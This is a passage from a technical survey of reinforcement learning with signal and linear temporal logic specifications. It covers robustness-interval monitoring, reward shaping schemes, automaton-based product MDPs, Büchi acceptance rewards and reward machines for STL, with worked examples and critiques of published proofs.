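The monitor can give a final verdict as soon as the interval lies entirely on one side of zero. Until then the verdict is "unknown", which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) treats as a third value beside true and false. The verdict on the car's run stays unknown until the last sample, because the gap might still drop to 0. If the gap had been 7 metres at t = 4, the interval for the whole specification would have been −4 to −1. The violation would then have been final, and the monitor could have stopped the simulation at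 that point.

The interval in the table does not account for how fast cars can move. If the gap changes by at most 4 metres per second, a gap of 11 metres cannot fall below 7 metres within one second. If the monitor had used this limit, it could have fixed the score of the distance clause at 2 after the sample at t = 5.

The interval computed by the recursive rules always contains every achievable score, but it can be wider than the exact interval Deshmukh and colleagues claim, because the rules treat each inequality separately even when several depend on the same signal. For example, if the monitor handles d − 8 ≥ 0 and 15 − d ≥ 0 separately, their largest possible margins are 12 and 15, so the rules give the band margin an upper end of 12, although no single gap d achieves more than 3.5. A verdict based on the computed interval is therefore safe, but it may come later than necessary.

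Deshmukh and colleagues tested early stopping on industrial models of automotive systems and on an automatic grader for an online engineering course. It saved 10% to 20% of simulation time in most experiments, while the monitor added less than 1%. The monitor also uses modest memory because it can discard samples that no operator still depends on. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) extends the interval method to the arithmetic-geometric mean for a related logic.

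The method depends on the formula having a deadline. If "the gap is always at least 4 metres" has no end time, a violation is always possible and the lower end of the interval never rises. For such formulas, Bartocci and colleagues describe scoring the part of the trace seen so far as if it were complete, and updating a fixed set of stored values with each new sample. That score can change sign later. Another option is to predict the rest of the run and score the prediction, but Deshmukh and colleagues warn that one cannot formally trust such a value while the data are incomplete.

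Reinforcement learning also needs scores for unfinished runs, because the agent receives a reward at each step. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use the two ends of the interval to score these runs. They prefer formulas with short time windows, for which the interval narrows quickly.

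## Turning the score into a reward

Robustness is a single score for a whole run, but standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward after every step, and that reward must depend only on the current state and action. To train an agent on an STL formula, researchers therefore have to change the reward, the state or both.

Q-learning, which much of the early work used, makes the mismatch easy to see. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the discounted return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm updates the entry:

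Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum is over all next actions a′, γ is the discount factor, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each observation moves the estimate. The trained agent takes the action with the highest entry for its current state.

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, explain why this doesn't work for robustness. Suppose a formula requires x to exceed 3 at some time before a deadline, and the agent is at x = 2. With one step left it should head straight for the region above 3, but early in the run it has time to do something else first, so the best action can differ even when the state is the same. If the agent must also stay in the region for a while, the best action also depends on its history, as with the car's settling clause. The form of the score is also a problem,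 because Q-learning maximises a sum, while the score is a maximum over the run for "eventually" and a minimum for "always".

### One payment at the end

The simplest remedy is to give the agent no reward during the run, then give it the run's score at the end. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) did this in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, using their own truncated linear temporal logic. Its formulas have margins like those of STL, but its operators don't need time intervals. Li and colleagues argued that a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge seldom knows how long each movement should take, and that a badly chosen time limit could make the task impossible for the hardware.

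The learning method, relative entropy policy search, doesn't need step-by-step rewards. It does a batch of runs with slightly different policy parameters and weights each run in proportion to e^(R/η), where R is the run's score. The new parameters are the weighted average of those used in the batch. The constant η keeps the new policy close to the previous one. With η = 1, a run that scores 1 counts about seven times as much as a run that scores −1. The policy has separate parameters for each time step, so it can act differently late in a run, but the method stores no history. Any formula of the logic can serve as the reward.

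Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with three joints, which had to reach a goal and stay there without touching two obstacles. They compared it with two hand-written rewards, one that gave 5 near the goal and −2 inside an obstacle, and another based on distances. Training on the formula produced higher-scoring policies in fewer trials, but the scores measured robustness, which favours policies trained on it. They then used the method to teach a Baxter robot a toast-placing task, in which it had to learn both how to reach and when to operate its gripper.

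A single reward for the whole run gives every step the same credit. If a car drives well for ten minutes and comes too close for one second, the score is negative but doesn't identify the second that went wrong. The algorithm has to find it by comparing many runs.

### Storing the recent past

Another group of methods kept Q-learning and enlarged the state. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the present state with a list of the last τ states. They considered formulas with a single "always" or "eventually" on the outside and an inner formula φ that looks only a limited time ahead. The list has to be just long enough to score φ once. In the version of Aksaray and colleagues, its length is

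τ = ⌈h/Δt⌉ + 1

where h is how far ahead φ looks, Δt is the time between samples, and the brackets round up to a whole number. In the car's settling clause, F[0,4] G[0,2](8 ≤ d ≤ 15), the inner formula looks two seconds ahead and the samples are one second apart, so τ = 3. The car's full specification doesn't qualify, because it joins two clauses with "and" at the outermost level.

An environment with m states has up to m^τ such lists. Aksaray and colleagues trained an agent on a grid of 16 cells, where it could move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, or stay in place. The agent had to visit two regions within every window of two steps, which again makes τ = 3. There are 16³ = 4,096 lists of three cells, but only 676 are paths the agent can follow. With a ten-step window, τ would be 11 and there would be about 3.3 billion such paths. The table needs nine entries for each path,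 one per action.

The longer state lets the algorithm score φ at every step, but the algorithm still adds up the scores when it should take their maximum or minimum. Aksaray and colleagues replaced the maximum with its smoothed version, (1/β) log(e^(βr₁) + … + e^(βrₙ)), and then dropped the logarithm, which leaves a sum. For an outer "eventually", the agent receives e^(βr) at each step, where r is the score of φ on the current list. For an outer "always", it receives −e^(−βr). To maximise the satisfaction probability instead of the average score, they used the same rewards but set r to 1 if the list satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't.

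They also state a theorem that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most log(T − τ + 2)/β, where T is the length of the task. A large β would then make the loss negligible. But the proof assumes that the policy with the highest average of some quantity also has the highest average of its logarithm, which is false when runs are random.

The "always" rewards with r equal to 0 or 1 give a counterexample. Each violating step lowers the total reward by the same amount relative to a satisfying one, so the expected total ranks policies by their average number of violating steps. Suppose one policy has one violating step in every run, while another has ten in one run out of five and none in the rest. The averages are 1 and 2, so the first policy gets the higher expected reward for any β. Yet it never satisfies the formula, while the second policy satisfies it in 80% of runs.

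Jones and colleagues had changed the update rule instead. For an outer "eventually", their rule moves the table entry towards the larger of the present list's score and the discounted best estimate for the next state. Without discounting, this gives the right answer for scores of 0 and 1, and also for real-valued scores if the environment isn't random. In a random environment with real-valued scores, the rule can underestimate a policy because it compares the present score with an average of later ones. Suppose the present list scores 1, and a coin toss two steps later decides whether the best later score is 0 or 2. The best score of the run is then 1 or 2, averaging 1.5, but the rule compares 1 with the average of 0 and 2 and records 1. Adding the best score so far to the state would fix this but make the table even larger.

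### Paying for each window

Neural networks made the table unnecessary, and later researchers focused on giving the agent feedback before the end of the run. In 2019 Balakrishnan and Deshmukh proposed one such method in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*. It covers formulas whose outermost operator is an "always" or "eventually" without a time limit. The method drops this operator and cuts the run into short segments. When a segment is complete, each state in it receives the score of the remaining formula from that moment to the end of the segment. The reward for a state therefore reflects what happened shortly afterwards.

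One of Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's examples is the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The usual reward is 1 for every step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre. An agent can collect this reward while the cart drifts slowly sideways, because the episode ends before the cart gets too far. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wrote a formula with tighter limits on angle and position, and a requirement that from any step onward, the cart's speed eventually drops below 0.01. With segments of 15 steps, agents trained on this formula kept the pole up for longer early in training than agents trained on the usual reward.

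Adding up window scores suits an outer "always" better than an outer "eventually". Suppose the reward for the car's settling clause is the sum of the scores of the two-second stretches that begin at each permitted start. The car that satisfied the specification receives −1 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −6. A car that keeps a constant gap of 7.9 metres receives −0.1 five times, a total of −0.5, although it never enters the band. "Eventually" requires only one good stretch, but the sum also includes all the bad ones. An outer "always" requires every window to score well, so a higher sum is usually a better sign. Even then, many windows with high scores can outweigh one violation.

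Singh and Saha instead give the agent, at every step, the score of the most recent window that is long enough to evaluate the whole formula. They tested this on six simulated robots that had to move forward, four of them without falling. The formula for a one-legged hopper, for instance, requires it to exceed a speed of 0.5 within 15 steps, and to stay high enough and keep its angle within a limit throughout 20 steps.

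Robots trained with their smoothed scoring rule travelled furthest in all six cases. The hopper covered 17.3 metres, against 12.1 with the ordinary minimum and maximum, and a simulated humanoid covered 26.8 metres against 6.7. The new rule improved speed more than compliance. With the ordinary score, the hopper and the humanoid already met the safety part of the formula in 99 of 100 runs, with almost the same average margins as under the new rule. Because of the shadowing problem, the ordinary score stops rewarding extra speed once the speed margin exceeds the safety margin. The new rule averages the margins and subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between the largest and smallest, so extra speed can still raise the reward, up to a point.

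In Singh and Saha's method, the policy receives only the current state, but the reward depends on up to 20 earlier steps. Two runs can therefore reach the same state and earn different rewards for the same action. This probably does little harm in steady running, where the recent past resembles the present. It would matter more for a task with stages, such as going to a place and coming back.

### Flags in place of histories

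An agent that must stay in a region for ten steps needs only a count of the steps spent there, not a list of its last ten positions. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020) use this observation in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, where they add one number between 0 and 1, called a flag, for each timed part of the formula.

The flag for an "always" part rises after each step on which the condition holds, up to a maximum of 1, and returns to 0 when the condition fails. The flag for an "eventually" part jumps to 1 when the condition holds and then falls gradually to 0. If the window contains τ samples, each rise or gradual fall is 1/(τ − 1) per step, so the flag has τ possible values. For the two-second stretch in the settling clause, these values are 0, ½ and 1, and the flag changes as follows over the car's trace.

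| t (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap d | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| flag before the sample | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

A stretch is complete when the flag is 1 and the current gap is in the band. At t = 2 the flag is 1, but the gap of 7 metres is outside the band, so the count starts again. The stretch is complete at t = 6.

The number of states is now the number of original states multiplied by the number of values each flag can take. The patrol task on 16 cells needs two flags with three values each, so it has 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 states instead of 676. With a ten-step window, it would have 16 × 11 × 11 = 1,936 states instead of 3.3 billion.

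Storing only flags limits both the formulas and the reward. Below the outer operator, a formula may combine any number of "always" and "eventually" parts with "and" and "or", but these parts can't contain further temporal operators. The flags record whether a condition held, but not by how much. The agent therefore receives the rewards that Aksaray and colleagues give for scores of 0 and 1. Venkataraman and colleagues also repeat the faulty bound that accompanies those rewards. Reward machines for STL extend the same kind of bookkeeping to an automaton that also issues the reward.

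### Staying inside a tube

The memory problem disappears if someone decides in advance where the system should be at each moment. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this with a spatiotemporal tube, a region of the state space that changes over time. By construction, every run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For the car, one such tube allows any gap of at least 4 metres before t = 4 and only gaps of 8 to 15 metres from then on.

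The agent's reward at each step depends on its position in the tube. If the tube is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward for state x is

k (r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖)

where k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the ball, highest at the centre and negative outside. The only addition to the state is a clock, because the present state and the time determine the reward. A funnel reward, which Saxena, Gorantla and Jagtap introduced in 2024, is similar, but it keeps the robustness value within bounds that tighten over time and covers only a fragment of STL.

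In principle, the tube method handles formulas with any nesting, because building the tube deals with the logic before training begins. However, the tube allows only some of the runs that satisfy the formula. A car with gaps of 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 7 metres satisfies the specification, because its gap is in the band for the first two seconds, but it leaves the tube described above at t = 5 and loses reward. The system must also be able to follow the tube, which is hard to ensure in advance without a model of the system.

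Jagabathula and colleagues trained a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a simulated spacecraft, each in 15 minutes to an hour. The cart-pole had to swing its pole up within 5 seconds, keep it balanced, and be in one region from 10 to 12 seconds and in another from 18 to 20. It briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds. A run that leaves the tube may still satisfy the formula, but the proof that it does no longer applies. Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no hard guarantee. They present plotted runs as evidence but report no success rates over repeated trials.

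The cart-pole's tube was a box, and for boxes the reward adds up the margins across dimensions. A large margin in one dimension can therefore outweigh a violation in another. With equal weights, margins of 3 and −1 give a reward of 2 for a state outside the tube. Using the smallest margin instead would avoid this but bring back the shadowing problem.

### Choosing the times first

A tube fixes one schedule throughout training. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) have the learning algorithm search for a good schedule instead. They start from the premise that an "eventually" is hard to learn mainly because it leaves the time open. The formula F[0,160] A ∧ F[0,160] B requires a robot to reach A and B within 160 steps, in either order. Once the times are chosen, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B, the task is a sequence of ordinary destinations.

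Their method, temporal grounded policy optimization, first splits the formula into things to reach, things to maintain and things to avoid, each with a time or an interval. Some of the times are variables. The car's settling clause has one variable, t′, which marks the start of the two-second stretch and can be anything from 0 to 4. If t′ is 4, the car must be in the band from 4 to 6 seconds, and the distance clause becomes a constraint that applies throughout.

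Besides the original state, the agent receives the chosen times, a clock, the number of subgoals completed so far, a flag for the current subgoal and a record of which constraints it has broken. Its reward has several parts:

- at every step, an amount proportional to its margin on the current subgoal
- a bonus for each completed subgoal
- a further bonus for completing them all without breaking a constraint
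- a penalty for a broken constraint.

At the end of the run, the agent also receives the run's robustness score. The flag checks a "stay" subgoal only at the beginning and end of its interval, so an agent can leave the region in between and still collect the bonus. The margin rewards and the final score discourage this.

The method chooses the times using the critic, a neural network that the training algorithm already maintains to estimate the return from a given starting point. The search begins with random times and repeatedly proposes shifting one of them by one step. It accepts the change if the critic's estimate rises. If the estimate falls by x, it accepts with probability e^(−x), so it can escape from a schedule that is only slightly better than its neighbours. During training, the method mixes these schedules with random ones and the best from earlier rounds, because the critic is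 unreliable at first. In the simplest environment, the success rate was 80.3% with random schedules alone, 53.8% with the critic's schedules alone, and 89.0% with the mixture.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on a moving point, a wheeled robot, a robot arm, a quadrotor and a four-legged "ant", with ten formulas for each. On the moving point, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 84.1% for a method that stored the entire history in the state. It succeeded in 86.5% of cases on the quadrotor and 61.6% on the ant, while most of the alternatives stayed below 10%. All the methods moved the ant with a walking controller trained beforehand, so they only had to choose where the ant should go next. The average gain in success rate over the best alternative was 31.6%, though Meng and colleagues don't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points.

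Their experiments on the moving point also show how much the form of the reward matters. With the clock and the flags in the state, but robustness as the only reward, the agent succeeded in 11.7% of cases. Adding the penalty for broken constraints raised this to 46.9%, and adding the margin rewards raised it to 84.6%. A single reward at the end thus seems to be a poor training signal for runs of a hundred steps, at least with the algorithm they used. Memory was just as important. With all these rewards in place, Meng and colleagues found that success fell to 47.5% without the flags and to 11.4% without the clock.

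The method doesn't yet handle disjunction ("or") or "always eventually" formulas, such as the patrol task that Aksaray and colleagues trained an agent to perform in 2016. Each could be translated into additional variables, but Meng and colleagues tested at most five time variables. The agent also chooses its schedule before the run begins, so if a car in front brakes unexpectedly, a start time that looked good at t = 0 may no longer be achievable. A fixed tube has the same drawback.

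### The average score and the chance of success

The policy with the highest average score isn't always the most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose policy A scores 10 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%, while policy B always scores 0.5. A's average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. Training on expected robustness therefore favours A, even though A violates the formula in 40% of runs and B always satisfies it.

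This could happen to a robot that must enter a room before a deadline, where the score is its greatest distance inside the threshold. A side door always opens but leads to an alcove only half a metre deep. The main door opens in 60% of attempts and lets the robot get ten metres inside. When it stays shut, the robot remains a metre outside.

Jones and colleagues offer a proof that, for "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. They assume that scores are bounded and that each list of recent states either always or never satisfies the inner formula. They also assume that lists further inside the satisfying set are at least as likely to exceed any given score. The room with two doors can meet all these conditions, so the result doesn't hold in general. The proof covers only the case where the satisfaction probability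 rises and successful runs get equally far inside the satisfying set, but policies A and B differ both in satisfaction probability and in how far inside their successful runs get.

In experiments, robustness has nevertheless often been the better reward, even when the goal is to raise the probability of satisfaction. Aksaray and colleagues trained two policies on the patrol task for 2,000 episodes, one with robustness as the reward and the other with scores of 0 and 1. In 500 test runs, the first satisfied the formula 93.6% of the time and the second 73.2%. Jones and colleagues found a larger difference on a similar task after 1,200 episodes, with 100% when the reward was robustness and 0% when it was satisfaction.

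Both papers attribute the difference to partial credit. A run that nearly satisfies the formula scores higher than one that fails badly, so the agent can improve before its first success. With scores of 0 and 1, all failures score the same, and the agent has to search more or less at random until it succeeds. Jones and colleagues note that the advantage comes from limited training, because with unlimited training a policy that maximises satisfaction probability can't do worse by that measure. Partial credit may not explain the whole gap in Aksaray and colleagues' experiment, where the second policy was rewarded for each satisfying window and so in effect learned to reduce the number of failed windows. On an easy task, reaching a region within seven steps, both of their policies succeeded in at least 99.9% of runs.

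Robustness also gives a usable signal when no policy can satisfy the formula. All policies then have a satisfaction probability of zero, but their average scores still show which comes closest.

The choice of reward function can change the ranking too. If policies A and B received −e^(−r) for a run with score r, as in Aksaray and colleagues' "always" reward with β = 1 and a single window, A would average about −1.09 and B about −0.61, so B would rank higher. With their "eventually" reward, e^r, A's lead would grow very large. The first function penalizes bad runs far more than it rewards good ones, and the second does the reverse.

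A designer can reduce the conflict more directly by capping positive scores. With a cap of 0.5, A's average falls to −0.1 while B's stays at 0.5. Negative scores don't change, so the agent still gets partial credit for near misses, but it gains nothing by increasing a margin beyond 0.5.

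## Automata that remember progress through a formula

A flag or a clock stores one fact about a run's past, and someone has to work out which facts a given formula needs. For LTL, a computer can do this by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. The automaton's current state contains everything about the past that still affects whether the run satisfies the formula. Automaton-based methods began with LTL's true-or-false tasks, and a version for all of STL appeared only in 2026.

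### From a formula to an automaton

Suppose a robot must visit place A, then place B, and never enter place C. In LTL this is

F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C

At each step the automaton reads a label, which is the set of atomic propositions that are true at that step. The translation separates what a formula requires now from what it requires of the rest of the run, using three equivalences:

- F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ
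- G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ X G φ
- φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)).

When a label arrives, every proposition outside an X becomes true or false. Whatever is inside an X becomes the requirement from the next step onwards. Each distinct requirement is a state of the automaton, and merging equivalent requirements leaves finitely many states.

For example, when the robot enters A, F(A ∧ F B) becomes F B ∨ F(A ∧ F B). The second part implies the first, so the formula simplifies to F B. If the three places don't overlap, the whole automaton has four states.

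| State | Still required | In A | In B | In C | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C | A visited | start | failed | start |
| A visited | F B ∧ G ¬C | A visited | both visited | failed | A visited |
| both visited | G ¬C | both visited | both visited | failed | both visited |
| failed | false | failed | failed | failed | failed |

A finite run satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in "both visited". If the agent visits B first, the automaton stays in "start", because that visit doesn't count.

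### Rewards on the transitions

A reward machine is an automaton with a reward attached to each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A designer can draw one by hand or derive it from a formula. For the robot, we can give a reward of 1 for the transition from "A visited" to "both visited" and 0 for all others, and end the run at "both visited" or "failed". Ending the run at "both visited" changes the task slightly, from "never C" to "no C before the task is complete". If the run continued, the robot could collect its reward and then enter C.

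The agent needs to know the machine's state as well as its own. The product MDP therefore has pairs (s, q) as its states, where s is a state of the environment and q is a state of the automaton. Its transition probabilities are

T′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

where L(s′) is the label of the new state and δ is the automaton's transition function. The environment moves as before, and the automaton follows. The reward now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. The agent doesn't have to know T, because it can run the automaton alongside the environment and update q after each step.

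For example, a corridor has six cells, with A in cell 1, B in cell 5 and C in cell 6. The robot starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. In cell 3 it should go left before visiting A and right afterwards, so no policy that always takes the same action in the same cell can complete the task. In the product MDP, cell 3 before the visit to A and cell 3 after it are different states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best return from cell 3 is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 in "start", where the reward is six steps away, and 0.9 in "A visited", where it is two steps away. The product has 6 × 4 = 24 states however long the run lasts, whereas a list of past positions grows with the time that the formula covers.

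### Tasks without an end

Some tasks have no final step. For example, the formula G F O₁ ∧ G F O₂ requires a robot to keep visiting two offices for ever, so no finite run completes it. An automaton for such a formula reads infinite sequences and must use a different acceptance rule. The simplest is the Büchi condition, which accepts a run that visits some accepting state infinitely often. In the automaton that Manganaris and colleagues give for the two offices, three states form a cycle, and the automaton returns to its accepting state each time the robot has visited both offices. The condition also covers the earlier task, because a successful run stays in the "both visited" state for ever.

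Deterministic Büchi automata, in which each label leads to exactly one next state, can't express every LTL formula. An example is F G a, "from some moment on, a is always true". Suppose a deterministic automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy this formula. If a is true at every step, the automaton must reach an accepting state after some finite number of steps. If a is then false once and true at every step afterwards, the automaton must reach an accepting state again. By repeating this forever, we get a run that the automaton accepts, although a is false infinitely often.

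Rabin automata avoid this problem with a more complicated acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton is deterministic and has one or more pairs of state sets, one bad and one good. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits bad states only finitely often and some good state infinitely often. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues based a reward on this condition, with a positive number for good states and a negative number for bad ones.

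Such rewards can favour the wrong policy. Suppose good states earn 1, bad states earn −10, and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that has to cross one bad state to reach a place where every step is good loses 10 and then gains at most 9. It does better by staying put and earning nothing, even though the Rabin condition allows any finite number of bad visits. A loop that passes through 100 good states and then a bad one earns a positive return, even though it visits the bad state infinitely often. A designer could adjust the rewards to suit one environment, but the right values depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

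Having several pairs creates another difficulty. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two rooms, and it can satisfy only the first pair in one room and only the second pair in the other. A reward based on the first pair doesn't guide the robot in the second room, so the robot may satisfy the formula in only half of its runs, although it could do so in all of them. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) used another kind of automaton in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* because of problems with Rabin-based rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes turning the Rabin condition into a reward as difficult and perhaps impossible.

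The replacement is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has two parts. The first part has no accepting states, but the automaton can jump from it to the second part without reading a label. The second part is deterministic, contains all the accepting states, and has no transitions back to the first. For the formula F G a ∨ F G b, the automaton has two possible jumps from its initial state, one to a state that requires a at every later step and one to a state that requires b. If the requirement fails after the jump, the automaton enters a trap state.

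In the product MDP, the jumps become extra actions for the agent. By jumping, the agent commits to a guess, for example that a will be true from then on. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the agent can't take back a wrong guess during the run, but it can guess differently in the next one. It can also wait and jump later. An automaton with unrestricted choices might force the agent to guess the result of a coin toss before the toss, and the product MDP would then understate the chance of success.

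### A finite return for endless acceptance

The Büchi condition has no bad states, so the reward never has to be negative. But the sum of rewards has to distinguish a run that visits accepting states infinitely often from one that visits them many times and then stops. Hahn and colleagues first solved this by giving each visit to an accepting state a small probability of ending the run with a reward of 1. As this probability approaches zero, only runs that keep visiting accepting states are likely to collect the reward. However, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that the reward arrives very late on average, so training needs long episodes. Without discounting, Q-learning can also settle on wrong values. For example, if every entry in its table starts at 1 and the agent is going round a loop without rewards,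 the updates leave the entries for that loop at 1.

In 2019 Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a scheme that discounts differently in accepting and other states. In the form used in 2026, it has one small constant r:

- in an accepting state, the reward is r and the discount factor is 1 − r
- in any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is 1 − r².

The return can be read as the probability that a run ends in success, if each visit to an accepting state ends the run in success with probability r and each visit to any other state ends it in failure with probability r². When r is small, a run that keeps returning to accepting states will almost certainly end in success, because r² is then much smaller than r.

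Suppose a run accepts at every fifth step. Its return G from an accepting state satisfies G = r + (1 − r)(1 − r²)⁴ G, so

G = r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − r²)⁴)

A run that accepts exactly 20 times has a return of at most 1 − (1 − r)²⁰, which it reaches if it accepts at each of its first 20 steps.

| r | Accepts at every fifth step for ever | Accepts at the first 20 steps only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
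| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.02 |

With r = 0.1, the run that violates the formula has the higher return, but with the two smaller values, the run that satisfies it does. If the discount factor were 1 − r in every state, the first run's return would be about 0.20 at r = 0.01 and would approach 1/5 as r shrank, because it would measure how often the run accepts. Using the factor 1 − r² for each step between acceptances makes the waiting time matter less as r shrinks.

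Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, as r approaches zero, the expected return of any fixed policy approaches its satisfaction probability. When the product MDP is finite, the policy with the best return also has the highest satisfaction probability once r is below some threshold. The threshold depends on the smallest difference between any two policies' satisfaction probabilities, which nobody can calculate without knowing the environment.

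They tested the scheme on a grid of 20 cells, with a discount factor of 0.99 in accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere. A robot had to reach one of several safe cells and stay there without entering an unsafe cell, but at each step it slipped sideways with probability 0.2. The automaton had 4 states, so its product with the grid had 80 states. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned to avoid a short route with a 20% chance of slipping into an unsafe cell and take a longer one that was certain to succeed. In a second task, the robot had to go back and forth between a baby and a charger, alert an adult if the baby woke up, and avoid a danger zone. The automaton for this formula had 47 states, so the product had 940.

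Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, maximise the average reward per step over an endless run instead of discounting. They found this more effective on a range of benchmarks. Their convergence guarantee applies when the agent can get from any state to any other and no finite beginning of a run can rule out the formula.

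### When rewards are too rare

Rewards derived from an automaton can be correct but very hard to learn from. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) describes a cart-pole task with a safety limit, a region to revisit and two targets to reach in order. The automaton for this task has three states, with 64 transitions from each. Only one of these transitions brings a reward, so an untrained agent may explore for a long time without receiving one.

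One method replaces the true-or-false labels with probabilities. If a proposition is true when a quantity g is positive, the method treats it as true with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The agent then has a probability for each automaton state instead of one definite state, and the reward changes smoothly with its actions. The learning algorithm can then use derivatives from a simulator to find small changes to the actions that would increase the return.

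Two algorithms that use such derivatives reached returns above 0.8 on the cart-pole task within 20 million steps. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that doesn't use them, learned nothing useful in any of five training runs of 100 million steps. The standard algorithms did equally well with blurred and unblurred rewards, so the benefit seems to come from the derivatives that blurring makes available. The paper also gives a bound on how much blurring can change the return, but the bound looks too small. Its proof considers only the case in which every proposition gets the wrong truth value at once, although a single wrong value can send the automaton to the wrong state.

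*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) gives the agent more information from the automaton. For each automaton state, the method finds the transitions that make acceptance impossible and uses their negation as a safety condition. It also lists the subgoals that would lead to progress. For "A, then B, never C", the safety condition is ¬C throughout, and the subgoal is first A and then B. A separate neural network learns to predict whether an action will lead to a safety violation, and the agent chooses only among actions predicted to be safe. Knowing the subgoals lets the method use hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed run as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended. The method works for formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it doesn't cover F G a.

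### Reward machines for STL

An LTL automaton has no clock, so it can't check a requirement such as "return within one second". *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt and colleagues, August 2026) adds one by translating an STL formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton. In an alternating automaton, the agent picks a branch at each "or", just as it picks a jump in a limit-deterministic automaton. At each "and", the automaton splits into copies, all of which must accept. Each copy has its own clock, so a new deadline can start while earlier ones are still running.

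The example formula requires a signal x to reach the region from 3 to 5 eventually and, from some moment on, to return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The agent first decides when to commit to the second requirement. From then on, each observation outside the region creates a copy of the automaton with a clock set to 0. That copy moves to an accepting state if x returns in time and to a failed state otherwise. Another copy stays in the accepting "committed" state to detect later departures.

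The reward machine stores the copies in a memory list, with one entry per clock value, and assigns each copy a probability so that the probabilities sum to 1. When a copy splits, the new copies divide its probability equally. The reward at each step is r times the total probability of the copies in accepting states. The machine also makes the inequalities probabilistic, as if the observation contained random noise. In the example, a position exactly on the edge of the region counts as inside with probability 0.5, and one that is 0.1 inside the edge counts with probability 0.6.

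The table shows the first four observations of their example run, with r = 0.1. The agent commits at the first one.

| Time passed | x | Committed | First deadline | Second deadline | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 | | | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 running, clock 0 | | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 met, 0.1 running, clock 0.9 | 0.2 running, clock 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 met, 0.1 failed, clock 1.2 | 0.2 met, clock 0.3 | 0.09 |

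At x = 3.1, a share of 0.6 counts as inside and stays in "committed". The other 0.4 counts as outside, of which 0.2 returns to "committed" and 0.2 starts a deadline. By the fourth observation, a share of 0.1 has failed permanently, although x was never actually outside the region after the agent committed. The agent can avoid such losses by staying further from the edge, so blurring rewards larger margins.

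### What a return of 1 guarantees

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. To get this return, the agent must earn the full reward r at every step, so every copy must be in an accepting state at every step. This means that no deadline has failed and the memory list has not lost an entry.

Few tasks allow a return of exactly 1. If the agent has to travel to reach a target, the automaton spends the first steps in a non-accepting state, so even the best policy gets a return below 1. This is true of both tasks in the paper's experiments. For returns below 1, the paper claims only that the expected return is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. It can't guarantee equality because nobody has shown that every STL formula has an alternating automaton whose choices the agent can always postpone safely, as it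 can with a limit-deterministic automaton.

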